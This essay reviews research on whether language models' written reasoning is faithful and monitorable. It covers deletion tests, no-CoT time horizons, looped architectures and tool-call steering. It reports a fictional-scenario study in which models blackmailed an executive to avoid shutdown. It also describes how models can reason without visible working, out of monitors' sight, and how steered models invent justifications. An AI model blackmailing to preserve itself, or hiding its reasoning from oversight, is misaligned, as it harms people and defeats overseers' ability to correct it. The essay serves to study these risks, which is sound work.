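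Some of the high figures may be inflated. When o4-mini was given a whole film review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. There were only two possible verdicts, so even guessing should have matched the original about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the researchers' program failed to read most of o4-mini's replies. If the program counted those replies as changed answers, o4-mini's 88% is inflated too.

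This had already happened once in the study, on a task about news topics, where the program at first picked up category names that Claude had mentioned in passing. Fixing the error raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its share of necessary steps from 73% to 3.5%. Nemotron's medical figure also deserves caution, since the model got only 26% of those questions right.

I put more weight on a smaller experiment with artificial reviews. Only 3% of Claude's steps were necessary when a review contained a single clue, compared with 35% when it contained opposing clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The share of necessary steps rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Deleting a sentence seems to matter more when the model has to weigh opposing clues.

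### Two reasons for one refund

Deleting a sentence can mislead in the same way as patching a component that has a backup: nothing changes, and the experimenter concludes that the model didn't use it. Suppose the shop's assistant writes two sentences about the leaking kettle:

1. The customer reports a leak, so the kettle is faulty.
2. A technician found a cracked seal, so the kettle is faulty.

Suppose also that it approves the refund whenever its reasoning contains at least one of them.

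| Sentences left in | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both | Approve |
| Only the leak | Approve |
| Only the seal | Approve |
| Neither | Refuse |

Neither sentence is necessary and each is sufficient, so the score is $0 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. A model that ignored its reasoning would get the same score. But this assistant does use its reasoning, since the customer would lose her refund if both sentences were deleted. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model ignored its reasoning. If deleting a sentence has no effect, that shows only that the answer didn't depend on that sentence, given everything else the model could still read.

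In the medical study, the exam question describes the patient, so the model can still read about the eosinophils after the sentence about them is deleted from the written reasoning. It can also copy the diagnosis from the sentence that names it, unless that sentence is the one deleted. The 88.9% is hard to interpret because Claude may have needed only the question.

Basu and Chakraborty do consider redundancy. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so that

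$$N \le \frac{1}{k}$$

For GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews, the inequality gives $k \le 1{,}000$, so there can be at most 1,000 routes. They mistake this maximum for a minimum when they say the figure would require at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. Two routes are enough to bring $N$ down to zero, as in the kettle example.

Deleting several steps at once tests redundancy better than deleting one at a time. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the steps in four models' solutions to mathematics problems could each be deleted on their own without changing the answer, at every level of difficulty. This doesn't mean that 90% of the text could be deleted together. In *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), removing all the steps that seemed to make little progress on school mathematics problems reduced accuracy by 5.38%. Merging those steps instead recovered much of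 the loss.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes a search for the shortest set of steps that still leads to the correct answer and would stop doing so if any step were removed. In the kettle example, either of the two sentences alone would be such a set. The set must also be something the model could plausibly have written after reading the question, because otherwise "the answer is B" would always be enough.

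### Four tests from 2023

Most of these experiments descend from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its reasoning averaged only four sentences. They altered it in four ways, each meant to rule out one way in which the text could be unfaithful:

- Cutting the reasoning short shows whether the model had already reached its answer (the forced answering of the previous section).
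- Adding a mistake and letting the model continue shows whether it ignores what it has written.
- Paraphrasing shows whether the wording carries a hidden code.
- Replacing the text with rows of dots shows whether the model benefits just from having more tokens to compute with.

In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the original 24%, so in this case the model followed the edited reasoning over the question.

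The effect of cutting the reasoning short varied greatly by task. The answer differed from the final one 44% of the time on algebra problems and 2% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the cutoff points. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it made almost no difference. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Similarly, R1 seemed to depend less on its written reasoning than the smaller models trained to imitate it. Lanham and colleagues couldn't say how much weight each test deserves.

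Later researchers have repeated the tests on newer models, with mixed success. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, compared answers with and without reasoning on 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. With five samples per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose to 89%. The test scores each sample separately, so taking more samples shouldn't change the average much, and I wouldn't rely on either figure for Claude.

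Cutting the reasoning short can also hurt performance in itself. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that with 30% of the token budget, Grok still scored 80 to 90%, while OpenAI's model fell to between 10 and 27%. A changed answer may therefore mean that the model performs badly when its reasoning is interrupted. Dots have a similar problem. Zaman and Srivastava use a single ellipsis because they found long runs of dots less reliable.

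Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, also checked whether the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when a planted error left its answer unchanged. In about a fifth of trials across eleven frontier models, the answer stayed the same and the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request, so it hadn't simply overlooked the change. It may have noticed the error and corrected for it, as a careful reasoner should. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how far the model's confidence drops after such an edit, which can detect effects too small to change the answer.

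### Letting the model write a different sentence

Deletion leaves a gap that the model wouldn't have left itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead return to the point just before a sentence and let the model write on from there 100 times. They keep the runs in which the new sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original $S_i$, and compare the final answers $A'$ from those runs with the answers $A$ from runs that keep the original:

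$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and grows as they diverge.

In 20 solutions by the 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, this method ranked sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt as the most important. Forced answering had ranked calculations highest. Both rankings can be right, because a calculation may supply the answer even though the model was bound to make it once it had chosen its plan.

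One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The model began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gave 20. At sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply. Forced answering misses this turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion.

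Resampling doesn't solve the problem of the two refund sentences, because a model that replaces the sentence about the leak may still write the one about the seal. Bogdan and colleagues say their method doesn't yet properly handle answers with several sufficient causes. The model may also bring back the deleted idea a few lines later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, keep resampling until it no longer reappears and count the attempts.

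One experiment removed sentences from models' reasoning in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Four open-weight models sometimes blackmailed him. Their reasoning included sentences that appear to state the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the models blackmailed the executive. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. This is some evidence that self-preservation didn't cause the blackmail, although a model could have such a motive without writing it down.

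Macar and colleagues also found that inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other runs had little effect on the decision. Models often ignored these sentences or soon overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated itself sometimes eliminated the blackmail entirely. Tests that rely on inserted sentences may therefore understate the influence of written reasoning.

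An influence can also be spread across too many sentences for any single deletion to reveal it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues showed a model a professor's hint and took reasoning it wrote that never mentioned the hint. They then added that reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

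### Removing the knowledge behind a sentence

Deleting "a leak counts as a fault" from the refund assistant's written reasoning may leave that information in the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) adjust the weights until the content of one reasoning sentence becomes less likely, then ask the question again and have the model answer without reasoning. They also test the model on other questions to check that they haven't simply damaged it, and its answers to those barely change.

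With Llama-3-8B on school science questions, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 40% of cases, while planting a mistake in the text did so in 16%. With Microsoft's Phi-3 on questions that need several facts, unlearning changed the answer less often than planting a mistake did, in 22% of cases compared with 50%.

An unchanged answer is again ambiguous. Tutek and colleagues list three explanations: the unlearning failed, the model had another route to the answer, or its explanation was unfaithful. They also had to restrict the test to questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, where it needed the text least. Because the model answers without reasoning in the test, a changed answer shows that the knowledge mattered, but not that the model used the written sentence. The method would be little help with the eosinophils, since that finding comes from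 the question, not the model's weights.

### Steps that look important

All this would matter less if a reader could tell from the text which steps had mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this with language models as the readers. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, which is how much the step raises the chance that the model ends on the answer it actually gave:

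$$A(s, a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the question and the reasoning so far, and $a$ is the next step. The team estimated each probability from 50 fresh continuations, and called a step consequential if they were 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar sentences about a possible error. The first said it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second, later in the solution, said the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

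Consequential steps were rare, at 1.8% of the total for Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. Language models asked to identify them did better than chance, but the best scored only a ninth of what measurement noise would have allowed. Training helped a great deal when the solution ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55 to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained readers ranked in their top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. When the solution ended in a right answer, the figure was 8 to 16%, against a ceiling of 72%. Part of the difference may be because the model suddenly states an answer at the end of some wrong solutions, which is easy to spot.

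A step with no advantage can still be logically required. If the refund assistant would always go on to mention the leak, the sentence that does so has an advantage of zero, even if the assistant would refuse without it. Du and colleagues regard this as desirable because the measure is meant to show whether a step changed where the model was heading. However, a reader could correctly see that a step was needed and still get no credit for it.

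Tutek and colleagues showed people 100 reasoning steps and asked how strongly each one supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step, or 0.27 after the team excluded steps whose unlearning had made the answer more likely. People's judgments of whether a step was a good reason for the answer were therefore a poor guide to whether the model relied on it.

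## Hard problems solved without written working

Many of the questions in the deletion experiments were easy enough that a model could have answered them with no written reasoning at all. A long problem ought to be different. If a model can't solve it internally, the text must do some of the work, and a reader can rely on it to that extent even if the model has no tendency to describe itself accurately. The argument has four premises:

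1. A model can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it writes a token.
2. It can go further only by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back.
3. The problem needs more consecutive steps than the limit allows.
4. The model uses words in roughly their ordinary sense.

If all four are true, the text contains some of the reasoning that produced the answer, in a form a person can read. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property.

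Whether a problem is too long depends on the model, so the argument can hold for one model and fail for its successor. A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning. As this capability rises, the argument covers fewer problems. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that language models could do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only with a chain of thought. That claim has been hard to maintain since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Korbak's co-authors, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

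### Estimating a time horizon

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long each one takes a person, and make the model answer without writing anything first. They then fit a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a problem, the model's chance of solving it is roughly

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}}$$

The horizon $h$ is the time humans take on problems that the model solves half the time, and $a$ controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as problems take humans longer.

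In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results in which Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, notes that both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

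An independent team got a similar estimate in September, with much more uncertainty. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The team tested Astra on 37 benchmarks, most of which needed only a one-token answer, and told it to answer immediately. Astra used no reasoning tokens.

Astra did too well for the curve to show where it starts to fail, scoring at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a plausible range from 13 minutes to no upper limit. The team therefore invented ten more benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, instead of inventing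 harder ones, gave 9 minutes.

A commenter objected that the team had no evidence for the zeros. The team replied that Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would probably fail on tasks lasting days. That seems reasonable, but it means the upper end of the range comes largely from an assumption. When the team varied the number and length of the invented benchmarks, the middle estimate moved between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

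The comparison with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, needs no invented tasks. These are some of the scores without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| Chains of linked lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

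The team used a different prompt for Astra and took one answer per question instead of eight, but these changes are unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the first four rows. The lookups are most relevant to the argument because each one depends on the result of the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error.

Using data up to April 2026, the same suite's developers predicted that no-CoT horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra probably passed both marks within months.

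### What a human minute measures

A horizon of 40 minutes measures a problem's difficulty by the time people need to solve it. It doesn't mean that the model thinks for 40 minutes or carries out 40 minutes' worth of consecutive steps. A student working on a competition problem spends time reading, writing, recalling theorems and trying approaches that fail. A model may recall the theorem at once and try several approaches in parallel, so a problem that takes a person a long time may need only a short chain of steps inside the model.

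Results on individual benchmarks fit this. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen and 1.5 minutes on Sudoku, compared with roughly 15 to 40 minutes on competition mathematics. Filling in a grid takes many steps that depend on one another, and there is little to recall. Because horizons vary so much by task, AISI's figure, which comes only from mathematics, may be close to the favourable end of the range.

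Astra's success rate also falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon isn't a sharp boundary. In the independent estimate that includes the invented tasks, $h$ is about 19 minutes and $a$ is about 0.55, which makes the curve very shallow. It predicts that Astra solves 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and 20% of tasks that take almost four hours. The four-hour prediction rests mostly on the invented tasks. But even the well-supported part of the curve implies that Astra fails many short problems and solves many longer ones, so the horizon can't show whether Astra needed its written reasoning for a particular answer.

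Extra tokens can also help a model without carrying any reasoning. When the independent team added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding ten numbers raised it by only 2 points, and lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning by 14. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing a model's reasoning with dots. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, so they presumably help by giving the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. If so, some of the improvement a model gets from writing out its reasoning may also come from the extra positions. A researcher who compares accuracy with and without reasoning could then overestimate how much the content mattered.

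### Passing through the same layers again

A developer can also raise the limit on consecutive steps by changing the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information passes through each layer once per token. In a looped transformer, it passes through some of the layers several times before the model writes the token. This is called recurrent depth. If $e$ is the state that enters the loop and $F$ is the block of repeated layers, then in outline

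$$s_{r+1} = F(s_r, e), \qquad r = 0, 1, \dots, R-1$$

A model with 40 layers that runs the middle 30 three times has the depth of a 100-layer model, with no extra weights to store. A result from the top of the loop can return to the bottom without becoming a token, which can't happen in an ordinary transformer. The number of passes per token is finite, so a long enough problem will still need written steps.

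*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a small open-weight model that runs its middle layers three times, and a research version in which the number of passes can vary. The research version had a no-CoT horizon of 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in its training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge didn't improve, which makes sense because looping adds computation but no new weights in which to store facts.

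The chain of thought became shorter with more passes but stayed legible. More of the work was probably happening between tokens, but an auditor who judged the text only by its readability would have noticed nothing wrong.

Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, notes that each extra pass through the loop makes both training and use more expensive, and looks for savings in models whose state settles towards a fixed point. Once such a model had fully settled, another pass would change nothing, so developers can't extend its internal reasoning indefinitely by looping more.

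### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The Information, a technology news site, reported in September that OpenAI had used a new technique to improve Astra, and that the technique may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites the same article as reporting that Astra is a looped transformer. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting. It says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, that this was unintentional, and that the model's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the looped architecture as a rumour.

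OpenAI has therefore confirmed that Astra's behaviour changed, but has not confirmed the proposed cause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper with Korbak, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

The measurements of Astra's no-CoT capability don't depend on who is right about this. Three passes multiplied the horizon of Thinking Machines' small model by about 2.3. The same factor would raise AISI's 6 minutes to about 14, well short of 40. The comparison is crude because the models differ enormously in size and the tests were different. Astra might also use more passes, if it loops, and looping isn't the only possible explanation.

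### Better prediction, less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, points to ordinary pretraining as another cause. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

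Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

The study examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect two stand-ins for monitorability. These are no-CoT capability and the ability to follow instructions about what written reasoning should contain. Lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase the model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

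A plausible reason for the link with perplexity is that written text contains many answers without working, such as the year in the journal citation that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed. To get better at predicting such text, a model has to calculate more in a single forward pass. draganover also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT capability. But this correlation is across finished models, so it can't separate the effect of better prediction from everything else that improves when a developer builds a larger model.

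If OpenAI is right, ordinary pretraining could lead to the loss of visible reasoning, even without an unusual architecture or any wish to hide something. Lower perplexity is a basic aim of pretraining, so a developer that wanted to preserve the need for written reasoning would have to give up some of that improvement.

### From December 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI had been more optimistic a year earlier. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some changed the model's input and tested whether a monitor could tell why the answer changed, as in the hint experiments. Others used problems with few possible solutions and tested whether a monitor could tell which solution the model had used, or whether it could predict a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task. The score was the square of the G-mean that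 Hase and Potts use.

Most of the frontier reasoning models that OpenAI tested were "fairly monitorable". Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reading the reasoning was much more informative than reading only actions and answers. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability and increased it early in training. OpenAI warned that two runs couldn't rule out a decline at larger scales.

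The same work contained an early sign of the November result. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to run the smaller model this way a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them was well off the trend.

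The findings from 2025 and 2026 are compatible because they are about different things. The earlier evaluations tested how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning that models wrote. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing its reasoning, and a model that doesn't need to write it may still do so. Korbak and colleagues had already distinguished between needing to think out loud and tending to do so. They expected that fewer tasks would need written reasoning as models improved, and they named recurrent depth as one way this could happen.

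By 2026, models had much less need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI has tracked the properties that make models monitorable, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models may also have become less likely to write out their reasoning, since Astra does so less often than its predecessors did.

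Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to measure how well their models reason without text and to publish monitorability results. This has partly happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability that includes an outside evaluation by AISI.

Training might strengthen a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even as its need to do so declines. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and in models without such damage it made the reasoning matter more to the final answer. But a chain of thought can be informative about an output just by stating it early, so this reward doesn't by itself ensure that the text explains how the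 model reached that output. It also doesn't restore the original argument, because a model that can solve the problem internally still doesn't need the text.

### Checking one answer

The weakest premise of this argument is that the problem is too long for the model to solve without written reasoning. Anyone relying on the argument for a particular answer can test that premise by giving the model the problem many times without letting it write out any reasoning. If the model is usually right, the premise is false, and the case for relying on the written reasoning needs other support. If it is almost never right, the text probably helped, though perhaps only by giving the model room to compute. Even then, the text may be incomplete. The thyroid study included this check, and its chains of thought still left out the influence of the patient's sex.

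The request about the leaking kettle was too short for the argument to apply. A person can compare two dates with a refund policy in under a minute, and even the older models in these tests could often solve problems of that length internally. In 2025, a reviewer could reasonably have assumed that a model had to work in writing through a disputed insurance claim that takes a skilled adjuster half an hour. With a model like Astra, she would have to check whether that was true.

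## The choice to call a tool, readable before the reasoning starts

Deciding whether to use a tool usually takes far less reasoning than solving a competition problem, so even a small model may be able to decide before writing anything. The refund assistant, for example, must either call the shop's eligibility program or reply to the customer directly. A model calls a program by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, argue that reasoning models can make this choice first and reason afterwards. They predicted the choice from activations recorded before the first word of reasoning, and could often reverse it by steering.

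### Reading the choice from the end of the prompt

The team mainly tested two small open-weight reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B, on two tasks. The first, When2Call, is an Nvidia benchmark that gives a model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the tools can't help. A call is the right choice in about 57% of cases. The second task combines two parts of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, one where a tool fits the request and one where none does. The researchers recorded whether the model called a tool, not whether that was the right choice.

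They then trained a linear probe to predict that choice from the activations at the last position before the reasoning. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random run that ended in a call above a random run that didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probe's was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and task, and above 0.95 for three of them.

For probes trained on later positions, scores were lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Activations in mid-sentence may mostly concern the next word, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model was reconsidering.

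In more than 80% of runs, the probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end, which almost always matched the model's action. In the rest, the early prediction pointed to the other action, either because the probe misread the model or because the model changed course while reasoning. Predicting a call every time would probably be right more than half the time on When2Call, so 80% is a real signal, but the reasoning may still affect some decisions. Early agreement was lower for GPT-OSS-20B, which the team tested in less detail.

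### Steering with the difference of two averages

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with the usual difference of two averages. Here the averages are of the activations before the reasoning, over runs that ended in a call ($\mu_+$) and over runs that didn't ($\mu_-$):

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Adding $v$ pushes the model towards a call, and subtracting it pushes the model away from one. A strength of 1 would move the average no-call state to the average call state. The team used much higher strengths, 4 to 12 in general and 10 to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. For each direction, the team tested 100 new examples in which the unsteered model had made the opposite choice. The table gives the share that flipped at the greatest strength.

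| Model and task | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Same, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Same, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

With reasoning on, the rates range from 11% to 79% (the paper's abstract gives 7% to 79%). As a control, the team steered with a vector of similar size that separated true from false answers in an unrelated logic task. This vector flipped none of the choices, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. The control isn't perfectly matched, because the team describes adding its vector "during generation", while the tool vector also acted on the prompt.

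Steering may have mostly flipped close decisions and often failed to flip firm ones. In seven of the eight comparisons with reasoning on, the model's unsteered reasoning was 1.4 to 2.7 times as long in cases where steering later flipped the decision as in cases where it didn't. This interpretation assumes that longer reasoning is a sign of a close decision.

### A volume control for "Baby Shark"

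In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark". Its only tool was a volume control, and the probe gave a 0.16 probability of a call. Without steering, the model reasoned that it could not play audio and told the user so. When steered towards a call, it again reasoned that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then suggested that the user might want the song played through that function. It concluded "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made the call.

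Steering the model away from a tool call produced a different kind of argument. In one case, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool was available. The steered model questioned whether the city name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much as it had without steering, and ended by asking for more information. In another case, it wrote at length about whether a weather tool might not accept the Mexican state of Quintana Roo, then made the same call as it had without steering.

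Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and sorted the change into one of six categories. They agreed in 62 to 93 of the 100 cases in each setting. Among the 161 induced calls on which they agreed, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user intentions in 108, and acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it in 48. The judges found invented support in only four of 88 suppressed calls. In the rest, they found visible wavering in 32, prolonged hesitation in 29 and a fluent argument for the new action in 23.

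Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rationalise choices that steering has forced on them. But the high rate of invention may be due in large part to the choice of cases. The team induced calls on requests where the model had originally declined to make one, often because no tool fitted. Any argument for calling a tool in such a case has to invent something or ignore an obstacle, which an argument against calling one rarely has to do.

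The word "rationalise" also assumes that the choice came before the argument. Steering might instead have made the volume control seem more relevant, and the model might then have reasoned from that distorted view of its tools to the call. The reader would see a smooth argument with no trace of the steering vector that caused it in either case, but the model would have decided before it reasoned only in the first.

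### What the prompt alone predicts

The main objection to the probe result is that the state before the reasoning depends only on the prompt. If $x$ is the prompt, $f(x)$ the state the model computes from it and $g$ the probe, then the probe's output is

$$g(f(x))$$

which is itself just a function of the prompt. A high score shows that the prompt predicts the choice. It doesn't show that the model has already chosen.

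Suppose the refund assistant calls the eligibility program whenever a message contains an order number. A probe could predict the call before the reasoning starts, but so could a search for digits. The assistant still might not decide to make the call until it has written a paragraph of reasoning that is much the same every time.

The choices in When2Call and BFCL may be easy to predict from the prompt text alone. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the no-call prompts in BFCL offer tools meant for something else, so a program that compared the words of the request with the tool descriptions might do well. Comparing the activation-based classifier with one trained on only the prompt text, using the same labels, would show how much the activations add. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unknown how much of the 0.95 the text alone would account for.

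*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on a related choice, which tool a model picks. Across several small models, a text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did. The team then shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's choice without changing the request. A classifier that ignores the order can't predict such a change. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the activations matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times, so they contained some information about the model's own choice. Qwen 3 4B showed no difference, and the difference in Llama 3.1 8B was too small to pass the team's test. These models named the tool immediately, without reasoning first.

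In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) ran the missing baseline on a different choice. Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. The result conflicts with the idea that models commit to a choice early.

| What the classifier read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompt text only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations after the reasoning | 0.976 |

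Before the reasoning, the activations gave hardly any more information than the text. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. Its activations at the end of the prompt predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text. This shows that the method can detect an early decision when there is one. The 0.976 is less informative, since by then the model may have written its conclusion, and the probe could be detecting that.

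The conversations were synthetic, and only about 13% of the moments called for speaking. Still, the contrast with tool calls is plausible, because the prompt often makes clear whether a suitable tool exists, while deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes judgment. If that explains the contrast, early probe scores reflect how far the prompt settles the choice more than how reasoning models decide in general.

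Other results look like replications but do not answer the objection. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that models' actual decisions to call a tool were readable on arithmetic and factual questions, most clearly near the end of the input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, obtained AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on six models, the largest being the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Their probe predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, not whether it would call one. The two can differ greatly, since the 70-billion-parameter model made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks meant to be easy enough to do without tools. Difficulty is also visible in the prompt, since multiplying numbers in the trillions is plainly harder than multiplying two small ones.

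### When the steering acts

Steering the signal changed the choice, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the flips don't isolate a decision made before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues added their vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the vector acted on every word of the reasoning and on the action itself.

The paper's own results suggest that the reasoning contributed to the decision. On When2Call, steering induced calls in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned and 29% when it didn't. If the vector had only changed a decision that was already made, reasoning would probably not have doubled its effect.

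A better experiment would steer the model only while it reads the prompt and stop before the first word of reasoning. If the steered model still turned up the volume for "Baby Shark", the change must have started before the reasoning. To find out whether it then travelled through the text, the researchers could swap the reasoning between runs:

- Give the model with the steered prompt its original reasoning, which concludes that it can't play the song. If it makes the call anyway, the change bypassed the text.
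- Give the unsteered model the reasoning written under steering. If it makes the call, the text was enough to produce the action.

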